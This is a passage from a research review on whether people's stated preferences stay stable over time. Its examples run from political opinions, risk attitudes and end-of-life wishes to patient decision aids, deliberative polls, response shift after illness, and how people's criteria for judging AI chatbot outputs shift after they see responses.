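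Even people who knew where the parties stood gave stable answers mainly when they agreed with their own party. On most issues, those who disagreed with it in the first interview gave very different answers in the second. Abortion and marijuana were among the exceptions. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on a given economic issue, and they suspect that many of those people have adopted their party's position. They acknowledge that people who care about an issue might instead choose a party that agrees with them.

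But sorting people by their first answer exaggerates this contrast. Imagine a loyal Democrat who supports her party's health plan but misreads the scale in the first interview. The survey records her as disagreeing with her party. When she reads the scale correctly four years later, she seems to have changed her mind. If one in ten knowledgeable Democrats misreads the scale in each interview, nearly all of those who misread it the first time will seem to switch back to their party's position, and the "disagreeing" group will look unstable although nobody in it has changed. Chen and Risen found the same problem in studies of choosing between posters.

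The comparison by knowledge doesn't have this flaw, and is good evidence that a lot of the instability comes from the opinions themselves, not just the questions. It is weaker evidence for the exact share of people with stable views. Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the noise is measurement error, because that would require removing the other kinds of noise first.

A steady answer isn't necessarily the person's own, either. Someone who adopts her party's position will look stable until the party changes that position. To find out whether she has an objective of her own, a researcher would have to ask her again after the party reverses itself.

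### Willingness to take risks

Researchers measure people's attitudes to risk by asking how willing they are to take risks, asking how often they do risky things such as smoking, or having them choose between gambles for money. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures covering all three approaches, and repeated them with 109 of the adults six months later. The self-reports were steadier than the gambling tasks. A general factor, which captures what a person's answers have in common and was drawn mainly from the self-reports, was highly reliable over the six months. But people's self-reports were only weakly related to their choices between gambles.

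Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues later pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 33 panels, with more than half a million respondents. They too found that self-reports and reports of actual behaviour were more stable than gambling tasks, although stability varied with the kind of risk and people's age. Agreement between different measures was again low.

Answers to a general question about risk are more stable than choices between gambles, although an economist might have expected the opposite because the gambles involve real money. The general question lets people draw on years of experience, which works like averaging many questions. A choice between two gambles captures only one decision, often a close one. Gambling tasks can also have low correlations because people behave alike, as most of the Warwick participants did when they picked the safer bet every time.

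The self-reports may also be steady for the same reason as the party loyalists' opinions. A man who thinks of himself as cautious can say so every year without considering how he actually behaves. And since the measures barely agree, the steadier one can't substitute for the other. Even if a client always gives the same answer when asked whether he is a risk-taker, that answer may not tell a financial adviser how he will react when his savings fall by a third.

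### Treatment near the end of life

Patients sometimes write down which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. Doctors may rely on those wishes years later, so it matters whether they change. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies, of which 24 reported enough to work out what share of preferences stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of the 24.

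How impressive that is depends on how much patients' answers differ from one another. If 90% of patients refuse a feeding tube at each interview, and each patient's two answers are unrelated, 82% will still give the same answer twice (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If patients split evenly, only half would match by chance, and 70% would indicate some stability. A percentage of unchanged answers is not much evidence of reliability until it is compared with the percentage expected by chance.

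Auriemma and colleagues also found that hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients generally had steadier wishes than older people without a serious illness. Wishes were also steadier among people with more education and those who had already done some planning for their care. Sick people and planners seem to have discovered what they want, since they have had more reason to think about the choice. But the sickest patients may also have had less time to change their minds, and people with firm views are probably more likely to plan in the first place. Wishes to refuse treatment lasted better than wishes to receive it. Changes in patients' health had no consistent relationship with changes in their wishes.

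Two interviews can miss a change that reverses itself. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2006), in *Context Changes Choices*, interviewed older adults every year, and also soon after a hospital stay if they had one. People wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after the hospital stay than before it, but by the next annual interview their wishes had moved back. The annual interviews alone would have missed this shift, which came around the time when a doctor was most likely to ask about their wishes. It isn't obvious which answer the doctor should follow, because people interviewed after a hospital stay knew what treatment was like but were still recovering.

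People don't always know that they have changed. In *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions* (2008), Stefanie Sharman and colleagues asked older adults about their treatment wishes, then a year later asked again and had them recall their first answers. Those whose wishes had changed often misremembered their first answers as matching their current ones. A patient who says "I've always felt this way" may therefore be honestly mistaken.

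### Values and life goals

People's answers to the most general questions change the least. Psychologists measure personal values by asking people how important they find things like security, tradition or helping others. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found strong rank-order stability, meaning that people who valued tradition more than others at the start mostly still did at the end.

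In *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (2021), Olivia Atherton and colleagues followed 251 people for much longer, from the start of college to about age 40. They asked about goals such as wealth, family, politics and religion. How people ranked relative to one another on these goals was moderately to highly stable over those two decades, but on average the goals became less important to them.

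Rank-order stability can't detect a change that everyone shares. Suppose three friends rate the importance of getting rich at 9, 7 and 5 out of 10 when they are 18, and at 6, 4 and 2 when they are 40. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1.00, although all three care much less about money than they did. The old ratings still show which friend is the most ambitious, but a financial planner who relied on them would be wrong about all three. The average can also hide change, because if one friend goes from 9 to 5 and another from 5 to 9, it stays the same. Researchers need both statistics, though neither describes a particular person.

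In the studies above, which range from policy opinions to life goals, people's general aims are more stable than their specific judgments. This is probably due in part to measurement, since studies of values usually combine several questions. But averaging doesn't explain all of it, because Americans' answers to a single question about which party they identify with are about as stable over time as an average of their answers to 25 policy questions. The studies also differ in their intervals and samples, so their figures can't be ranked precisely.

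General aims may also last because few choices conflict with them. A woman can value helping others all her life while moving from missionary work to medicine to tax policy, and knowing that she valued this would not have helped much in predicting any of those choices. In ten years, our traveller will probably still want to get to family weddings without wasting money, but the amount he would pay to avoid a long layover may change by next summer.

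### How people want an AI to behave

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the longest retest of what people want from AI systems. For a 2023 study called PRISM, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences telling an AI language model how it should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them came back. The share of them who used a language model daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025.

Kirk and colleagues showed 530 people what they had each written in 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did. Everyone could then edit the old text to reflect what they wanted now, and 248 people (46.8%) did. Since only 42 people had not agreed, at least 206 people changed an answer they had just said still represented them.

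Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, at 121 characters, or about twenty words, on average among people who made any. But length is a poor guide to an edit's importance. Adding the word "not" takes four characters and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while someone can rewrite a whole sentence without changing its meaning. The researchers had a language model sort the edits into categories, which ranged from corrected spelling to rules that people had softened, dropped or replaced.

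The 92% could reflect stable views or just a willingness to accept an old answer. People saw their earlier answer, and knew it was theirs, before saying whether they still agreed with it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often went along with answers that weren't even their own. Many people in PRISM had also asked for things that hardly anyone would reject, such as honesty, politeness and a lack of bias, so they could agree again without having kept any particular view since 2023. And people who misremember their old opinions as matching their current ones, as Sharman's older adults did, will tend to say yes when asked "is this still what you want?"

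A fairer test would show some participants a stranger's answer, tell them it was their own from two years ago, and count how many accept it. If 85% did, a 92% acceptance rate for people's real answers would mean very little. If only 40% did, the same 92% would be strong evidence that people's wishes had lasted. A version without deception would ask people to write a new answer before they see their old one. Judges who don't know who wrote which answer would then try to match each new answer to the old one by the same person.

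The editing task has a similar problem. Under the instructions, people could leave the text alone if it already reflected their preferences, and the task came at the end of an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. Leaving the text alone was the easy option, which makes it more notable that nearly half of them edited it.

Kirk and colleagues also compared the topics in the 2023 texts with those in the 2025 texts. Of twenty topic clusters, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%. But more than half of the 2025 texts were unedited copies of the 2023 texts, which partly explains the lack of change in the other nineteen clusters. The one increase is also hard to interpret, because people had just spent most of an hour judging how personalised various chatbots were, which could have suggested the idea to them.

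Another part of the study provides evidence that doesn't depend on people endorsing their old answers. Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on the ratings that all the PRISM participants had given to AI responses in 2023. They trained a second on the same ratings but also let it adapt to each individual's. In 2025, people talked to these two chatbots and to the original, which had not been trained on the ratings, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher than the original, and the one adapted to them personally only about 1.5 points higher still.

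People's ratings from 2023 helped predict what they would like in 2025, but most of the benefit came from tastes they shared, such as a taste for longer responses. The gain from individual tastes was small, which could mean that those tastes had changed in two years, that each person's ratings were too noisy to learn much from, or that people's tastes didn't differ much to begin with. Collecting the same ratings twice from each person in 2023 would have helped to distinguish noisy ratings from changed tastes.

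Kirk and colleagues also report a figure for "human self-consistency", which measures agreement within a single trial, not over time. In each trial, people ranked four chatbots and also rated each one from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared the two. The same chatbot came first in both 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means that people ordered an average of about 4.7 of the six possible pairs of chatbots the same way.

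Kirk and colleagues use this figure as a ceiling for AI systems that simulate people's judgments, reasoning that a simulation can't be expected to agree with a person more than the person does. But it measures procedure invariance, which is whether two ways of asking agree, in this case a few minutes apart. It could be too low as a ceiling, because people's rankings might match their own earlier rankings better than they match their ratings. It is probably too high as an estimate of how well such judgments last for two years. To measure that, the researchers would have to show people the same four conversations again, after enough time for people to forget their rankings.

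## How new information moves what people say they want

People who answer the same survey years apart have usually learned something in between. In an information trial, researchers supply the new information themselves, often to a randomly chosen half of the participants. They can then be fairly sure that the information caused any difference between the two halves' choices. But they can't tell from the choices alone whether it changed what people believe or what they are trying to achieve.

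### One switch, two possible causes

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation that will either cure her or cause a complication. She values full recovery at 100, living with her symptoms at 60 and the complication at 0. If p is the chance that the operation works and v is the value she puts on living with her symptoms, she should have the operation whenever 100p is greater than v.

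| | Chance of success | Value of the operation | Value of living with symptoms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 80 | 60 | Operation |
| After her doctor gives a lower success rate | 50% | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| After she hears from other patients instead | 80% | 80 | 85 | Wait |

A patient who has chosen an operation might switch to waiting because her doctor corrects the success rate, even though her aim is unchanged. She might also switch because hearing from other patients leads her to value life with symptoms more, in which case her aim has changed. A record of her choices would be the same in both cases.

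A researcher could tell whether her belief or her values had changed by asking her for p and v as well as her choice. He could also hold the belief constant by asking, "If the operation worked 80% of the time, would you have it?" She will say yes if she has only learned the lower success rate, and no if she has come to value life with symptoms at 85.

But asking for v straight after the news can mislead. As she starts leaning towards waiting, she might rate life with symptoms at 70, even though her doctor told her nothing new about it. The students choosing between two jobs similarly came to favour the features of the one they took. Their shift had mostly faded a week later, so the researcher should ask her again after a week.

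### Decision aids for patients

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that set out a medical choice, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help people work out which features of the options matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the largest review of these aids, pools 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and provides strong evidence that they change beliefs. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who got usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately.

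It's less clear how much decision aids change choices. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that people who used an aid were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 12% less likely to choose PSA screening for prostate cancer. But *Prostate cancer decision aids ‘make no difference’*, an article on the Australian medical news site AusDoc, describes another review of 19 trials with more than 12,700 men, in which the aids had no effect on whether men chose screening. Some of the men may still have changed their minds, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

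Across 21 trials, people who used a decision aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice in line with their values, according to Stacey and colleagues. The American Academy of Family Physicians puts the difference at 18.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that about 25% of people made such a choice without an aid and about 43% did with one.

Whether that shows the aids help people pursue their own aims depends on how the trials scored a match. AAFP notes that most used a measure that combines a person's knowledge, their attitude to the option and whether they took it up. A person counts as having made a good choice only if they know enough and act in line with their attitude. Suppose 80% of people act in line with their attitudes with or without an aid, while the aid raises the share who know enough from 31% to 54%. If knowing enough and acting in line with one's attitude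 are unrelated, the share who count as having made a good choice rises from about 25% to 43%, even though people's choices fit their attitudes no better than they did without the aid.

An attitude to a test isn't an aim, either. A man who thinks a PSA test is a good idea may want to live as long as possible, or he may wrongly believe that the test has no downsides. If a leaflet changes his attitude, it may have changed either his aim or his beliefs about the test, as with the patient who switched.

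People who used a decision aid reported being less undecided about their values, by about 8 points out of 100. They may have discovered what they wanted, or made up their minds while filling in the exercise. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, studied an exercise that uses a series of trade-offs to work out how much weight people give each feature. It improved the fit between people's values and their choices, but they felt no clearer about what they valued. Feeling clear is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's choices fit their values, just as confidence was a poor guide to consistency among Hoeffler and Ariely's students.

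If the aids had stopped many people from choosing against their own aims, we might expect those people to regret their decisions less. Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret. But people tend to come to like what they have chosen, which could hide a difference between those who chose well and those who didn't.

### A weekend of argument

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public fills in an opinion questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and meets to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. The participants then fill in the same questionnaire again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the method, wants to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

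Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on America in One Room, a poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times without attending.

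Some of the changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Republican support for allowing immigrants who came illegally as children to stay in the United States rose from 36% to 61%. But the parties ended up no closer on a Green New Deal. The control group hardly changed, so news events and the experience of answering twice can't explain the shifts.

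The figures for people with the strongest views can exaggerate change because they group people by their first answer, as in the surveys of party supporters. For example, Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.49 on average after the weekend. A fair comparison would be with people in the control group who also started at 10. The averages for whole parties don't have this problem.

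In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a single score. Ten months later, participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. According to PolicyEd, a website that explains policy research, participants' feelings about the other party had mostly reverted too.

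A difference in how people planned to vote did last. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement among the participants. They also argue that the reversion doesn't matter when a government is consulting the public, because it wants the judgment people reach while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for a single decision, but harder to defend if the government wants to know what people will want in ten years, when the policy is still running.

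None of this shows whether anyone's aims changed. A Republican who now wants to admit more refugees may have learned that the government screens them more thoroughly than he thought, or he may have come to care more about refugees. All 47 questions were about policies, so people with either reason would give the same answer.

### Whether the discussion or the information does the work

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean, because people hear more arguments for the majority's side and shift to fit in with others. If he is right, a deliberative poll could measure the effect of group discussion rather than participants' considered views. Fishkin and colleagues reply that their participants got balanced materials, never voted as a group and gave their final answers in private.

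An experiment in Tanzania tested both the effect of discussion and Sunstein's prediction. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, asked about 2,000 adults what to do with it. They randomly invited some to watch a documentary about gas and others to watch it and then deliberate for two days. A knowledge test showed that both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions detectably. Their support for handing out the gas money as cash fell sharply, and their support for selling gas abroad rose.

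Sandefur and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discussion groups and facilitators. The groups had about fifteen people each, and by chance some started out leaning one way and some the other. According to Sunstein's argument, those groups should have moved further apart. They didn't, nor did people drift towards the views of their facilitator or of the men in their group.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but comparing groups can only detect influences that differ between them. Everyone who deliberated could hear from the same experts. If people had simply deferred to those experts, every group would have moved in the same direction, whichever way it leaned at the start. The fall in support for cash also brought people closer to the Tanzanian elite, which opposed cash.

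The equal knowledge scores also don't show that the discussion changed people's aims, because a quiz about gas wouldn't pick up everything people learned. A farmer might hear from a woman in another region that officials there pocketed the last round of payments, and turn against cash because he now expects it to be stolen, even though he still wants his neighbours to get the money.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist, complained in 2015 that much of the research on deliberation ignored how participants persuade one another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines the arguments people make and links changes of opinion to people taking up well-reasoned ones. If this is right, people aren't just copying each other. But a good argument can change someone's mind about what a policy will do or about what is worth wanting, and a score for the argument's quality doesn't distinguish between these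 two changes. The Tanzanian researchers could have asked people, before and after, what results they expected from cash payments and how much they cared about each one.

### What people will pay once they know more

Surveys used to put a money value on the environment have to describe it first, and the description affects the value people give. In *The Impact of Information on Environmental Commodity Valuation Decisions* (1990), John Bergstrom, John Stoll and Alan Randall found that people valued wetlands in Louisiana more highly when the survey gave more information about what the wetlands provided.

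New information could easily change what people say they would pay for something without changing their aims. Suppose a woman would pay $10 a year to protect birds and $30 to protect her street from floods. If she thinks a marsh is only good for birds, she will offer $10 for it. If the survey tells her that it also holds back floods, she will offer $40. If this explanation is right, the news should raise offers mostly among people who already worried about floods. If people who live on a hill raise their offers just as much, they are reacting to something else, such as a hint that the researchers think the marsh is important.

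Another experiment, on cold-water corals off Norway, suggests that information can change how much people offer for a good even when it has little to do with the good itself. For *The Value of Familiarity* (2014), Jacob LaRiviere and colleagues gave people a quiz about the corals and told some of them their scores. Among people who had done well, those who were told their score offered more to protect the corals. The score contained no facts about coral, so it can't have corrected a belief about what protection would achieve. It may have made them more confident in a value they already held, or made them feel like someone who cares about coral.

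### After an illness

People who live through a serious illness often say that their priorities have changed, and some patients with life-threatening diseases report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. Researchers call this response shift when the change in people's answers isn't fully explained by a change in what they are rating. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe three ways it can happen. After a kidney stone, a man may rate his usual back pain 3 out of 10 instead of 5 because he now has a worse pain to compare it with (recalibration). After a car crash leaves her disabled, a woman may care more about her relationships and less about what her body can do (reprioritisation). Someone who has been depressed may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health (reconceptualisation).

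Only the woman who survived the crash has clearly changed what she wants. The man with the kidney stone wants as much relief as he did before and has changed only how he uses the scale.

Recalibration also seems to be the larger effect. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, and 87% of them found some response shift. The typical recalibration was between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while the typical effect of changed priorities or concepts was rarely above 0.15. But the two figures come from different methods. Most of the recalibration estimates come from asking patients to rate their earlier health again, while most of the others come from statistical models of how answers to different questions are related.

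Asking patients to look back is an unreliable way to measure recalibration, because they may misremember. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* compared what 44 people with spinal cord injuries said about their health at the time with what they said about it later. Between the second and third interviews, their average rating fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but at the third interview they recalled an improvement of 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, but the mismatch is what we would expect if people assume they have improved and infer their past health from that assumption.

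Some studies ask people directly about their objectives. In one method, patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. They repeat the exercise months later.

| | Work: rating | Work: points | Family: rating | Family: points | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
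| After, with her old priorities | 30 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 55 |
| After, with her new priorities | 30 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Her quality of life fell 25 points by her old standards but only 10 by her new ones. A single question about it would not have shown the difference.

Sawatzky and colleagues report that 68.2% of people showed a response shift in the studies that used this kind of method and gave a percentage. That figure may overstate how often illness changes what people want, because some studies count everyone who names at least one different area the second time. If each of a patient's five areas has an 80% chance of coming to mind again, 67% of patients will name at least one different area (1 − 0.8⁵), even if none of their priorities has changed. To rule this out, researchers would need to ask the same questions of similar people who hadn't been ill, or ask the patients twice in one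 week.

In one study covered by *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview research, two patients seemed to weigh parts of their lives differently over time. But many patients said very little, or used different words for the same problem at different interviews. For example, a man who says "my job" in March and "money" in September may have the same worry both times.

*An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* infers people's priorities from how they rate their health instead of asking for them. It followed patients with fractures for 18 months and found that how much mobility, self-care and usual activities mattered to their ratings differed substantially between the early and later phases. Their priorities may really have changed. But the questionnaire offers only three levels for each kind of problem, so "some problems" with walking could mean crutches in the first month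 and a slight limp a year later.

One way to check whether a patient's new rating reflects what she wants is to ask whether she would have an operation. If she now rates life with her symptoms at 85, then under the scoring used at the start of this section she should turn down an operation with a 70% chance of success. If she would have it, she has probably recalibrated the scale, so her 85 means something different from her earlier 60.

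### Learning what a life is like, or settling for it

Patients often rate a condition as less bad than healthy people imagine it to be. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues think that most of this gap probably comes from measurement methods (*Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, 2011). If part of it is real, health services that compare the benefits of treatments have to decide whose values to use. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) examines that choice.

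One argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like, so healthy people are mistaken about the facts. The opposing argument is that patients may have lowered their expectations. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of this debate, gives the example of a slave who is content and says he prefers slavery to freedom. Slavery still harms his interests, so his own rating isn't a good guide to how bad slavery is.

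Our patient's move from 60 to 85 could fit either argument. She may have learned from other patients that the symptoms are easier to live with than she feared. Or she may have stopped wanting the things the symptoms prevent, because she doesn't expect to have them again. If her old wishes returned when a better treatment appeared, that would suggest the second explanation. If she had only corrected a mistake about life with the symptoms, a new treatment would give her no reason to think that life was worse than she now says.

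### Whether people can deliberate about ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about how to reach our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. If he is right, new information can change only the means people choose. But several philosophers have argued that people also work out what their ends are as they deliberate.

John Dewey, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), argued that people can't judge an end without considering what it takes to reach it. He borrowed a story by Charles Lamb about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then build houses and burn them down whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this wouldn't be absurd if the value of pork had nothing to do with the means of getting it. An economist could agree that it's absurd and explain why without assuming that the villagers' ends changed,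 since they presumably valued their houses all along.

David Wiggins argues in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that many ends are too vague for anyone to look for a means to them. A man who wants a satisfying career can't find out what would bring one about until he has decided what would count as one, and that decision isn't a discovery about cause and effect.

Henry Richardson worked this out in detail in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end by adding details, such as when, how or for whom, so that anything that meets the narrower end also meets the original one. Our patient might want to "get her life back" and then decide that this means teaching again by September. A cure that takes a year would no longer meet her end. Richardson thinks people can also revise or drop an end when they can't make it fit with the others, and that they should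 judge the result by how coherent the whole set is.

A specification's fit with a person's other views isn't enough to justify it. The students who minded cubicles more because a job was in a dull part of town also ended up with coherent views, but a job's location is not a good reason to mind cubicles more. A specification is more convincing if the person can give a reason for it that relates to the original end, and still accepts that reason after making the decision.

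The usual reply to all three philosophers is that deliberation only uncovers a more basic end. The patient's change from 60 to 85 can be explained this way. Suppose she would value life with symptoms at 90 if she could still teach and at 30 if she couldn't. At first, she thinks the chances are even, which gives 60. After talking to other patients, she thinks the chance of teaching is about 92%, which gives 85. The change came from a new belief about whether she could do what she had wanted all along, although it looked like a new aim.

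This is a good explanation if she cared that much about teaching before she talked to anyone, which a researcher could have checked by asking her then. But someone can always offer an explanation of this kind afterwards. If she also changes how much she values teaching, the defender of basic ends can say that she really wanted to be useful. If she changes her mind about that too, the defender can say that she really wanted a good life. That end is so vague that it would have fit whatever she chose.

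A fairer test would be to record people's basic ends beforehand and see whether these predict how people later specify them. Imagine two patients with the same symptoms who both want to get their lives back and who hear the same facts. One decides that this means teaching, and the other that it means living without pain. If a careful interview beforehand could have told them apart, they already had different ends, and deliberating brought these out. If it couldn't, and neither has made a mistake, they settled part of what they wanted by deliberating, and a surgeon with an accurate record of what both wanted at the start would not have known which one to operate on.

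## What people ask for after an AI system has answered

People often need something to react to before they can say what they want. An AI system can produce a draft, a plan or a list of options in seconds, and people often reply by asking for something different.

In 1989, long before today's chatbots, the information scientist Marcia Bates criticised the usual model of a search, in which a person has one fixed query and the system finds the documents that match it. She argued that people gather information bit by bit, as if picking berries, and that what they read changes both their search terms and what they are looking for. A student who starts with the causes of the First World War may end up searching for railway timetables. A record of the student's searches would look the same whether she had found better material for the same essay or a different essay to write.

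### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for a similar change in how people judge AI outputs. They built EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check more outputs than they can read. A language model proposes criteria, such as length or tone, and the developer edits them. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

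This works only if the grades reflect one standard. Nine industry practitioners tried EvalGen on a prompt that extracts the names of things, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people, for example, had a rule that every extracted item should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke it, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

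Another participant noticed that some outputs kept hashtags, as in "#Nike", while others gave just "Nike", and began to wonder which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. People also disagreed about hashtags, with one wanting the company's name without the symbol and another wanting no names from hashtags at all.

The hashtag rule depends only weakly on the outputs. Anyone who had thought about tweets for long enough could have written it in advance, and the output served as a reminder. The proper-noun rule depends on the outputs more strongly, because nobody would have had a reason to relax it if the model had been more accurate. The two people who relaxed it may have decided that a stray common noun does no harm, and so learned something about their own standard. Or they may have wanted a clean list as much as before and settled for what the model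 could do. Asking whether they would switch to a model that made no such mistakes would help distinguish between these explanations.

This kind of drift can make an automatic check look worse than it is. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 30 contain only proper nouns, 50 contain mostly proper nouns and 20 contain hardly any. A developer would pass 30 outputs if she required all proper nouns, and 80 if she required most. If she switches from the first rule to the second halfway through a shuffled pile, she will pass about 55, including about 25 of the 50 middling outputs. A check that applies one rule must pass or fail all 50, so it can't agree with more than about 75 of her 100 grades. The developer might then spend a day rewriting the check because her grades were inconsistent.

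She could check whether her standard had drifted by grading the same outputs again. If her grades were just noisy, they would change in both directions, and early grades would change as often as late ones. If her standard had drifted, most changes would be from bad to good and would be among the outputs she graded first.

Grades can also hide drift. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't believe it was bad. People who put prices on noises may likewise stay consistent by remembering what they said before.

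Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they judge outputs. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and participants who started that way still refined their criteria as they graded more. But the study had only nine participants, too few to support such a general claim, and no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about tweets without seeing outputs. Most participants were working on a task the researchers had given them. Someone whose business depended on that list of companies might already have decided what to do about hashtags.

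### Criteria written before and after seeing an output

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, made the comparison more systematically. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used the services of one or the other. Each person worked through three requests to an AI system, such as one for advice on losing weight. For each request, they wrote criteria for a good response, read three responses from different AI models, and could then refine their criteria or add new ones.

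The dietitians wrote an average of about 22 criteria each before seeing any responses, and refined or added about 26 afterwards. The subjects of the criteria changed more than the number. None of the first criteria were about whether the response was easy to understand, but about four of the later ones per person were. Criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 per person to 0.6. That drop doesn't mean the dietitians stopped caring about follow-up questions, since they had no need to repeat criteria they had already written.

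Many of the new criteria were reactions to mistakes. When a response recommended certain diets, one dietitian added that it should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. She presumably already objected to the paleo diet, and her aim of keeping clients away from harmful diets was the same as before. She had no reason to mention the paleo diet until she learned that an AI system might recommend a harmful diet.

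Other criteria are harder to explain this way, because people also asked for things the responses already did well. Some experts began to want bulleted lists or encouraging language after reading responses that had them. Experts' and lay users' criteria also became more alike. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether people were "overfitting", or tailoring their standards too closely to the few examples they had seen.

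The study can't answer that question, because everyone saw the same responses. In the second stage, people also had about 15 more minutes and were asked what they liked, disliked or would change. People given the same time and questions but no responses might have added criteria too. To test for overfitting, researchers could give half the dietitians responses with bulleted lists and the other half equally good responses in paragraphs. If both halves then asked for lists, the dietitians probably already preferred lists, and seeing responses prompted them to say so. If each half asked for the format it had seen, the criterion came from the responses.

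### What a follow-up message can mean

Records of real conversations with chatbots cover far more people than these studies do. One of the largest public collections is WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages people sent.

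| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% | 36% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% | 7% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% | 2% |

The 40.40% is not the share of people who moved on to a new aim, nor is the 26.51% the share who changed their minds about what they had asked for. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to plan his free day in Lisbon after his sister's wedding and receive a schedule of museums.

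| What he writes next | Likely type | What happened to his aim |
|---|---|---|
| He points out that the plan is for the wrong day | Another attempt, with feedback | Nothing, because the chatbot made a mistake |
| He adds that his mother is coming and can't climb stairs | Another attempt, with feedback | Nothing, because he had left out a detail |
| He says the plan looks exhausting and asks for one museum and a long lunch | Another attempt, with feedback | He discovered or formed part of it on reading the plan |
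| He asks for a taxi number | New request | Nothing, because this is the next step |
| He drops the plan and asks how to get home a day earlier | New request | It may have changed |

A change of aim can fall into either class. "New request" covers unrelated questions and substantial rewrites of the original request, while "another attempt, with feedback" covers corrections, clarifications and smaller refinements. The logs also don't identify people who read the answer, realise they want something else, and close the window.

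Attempts with feedback become more common as conversations go on, and they make up 83% of the messages people send after the fifth turn. Conversations that go well tend to end early, so in many of those that reach a sixth turn, the chatbot still hasn't done what the person asked for at the start. The increase therefore doesn't show that people's aims become less settled as they talk.

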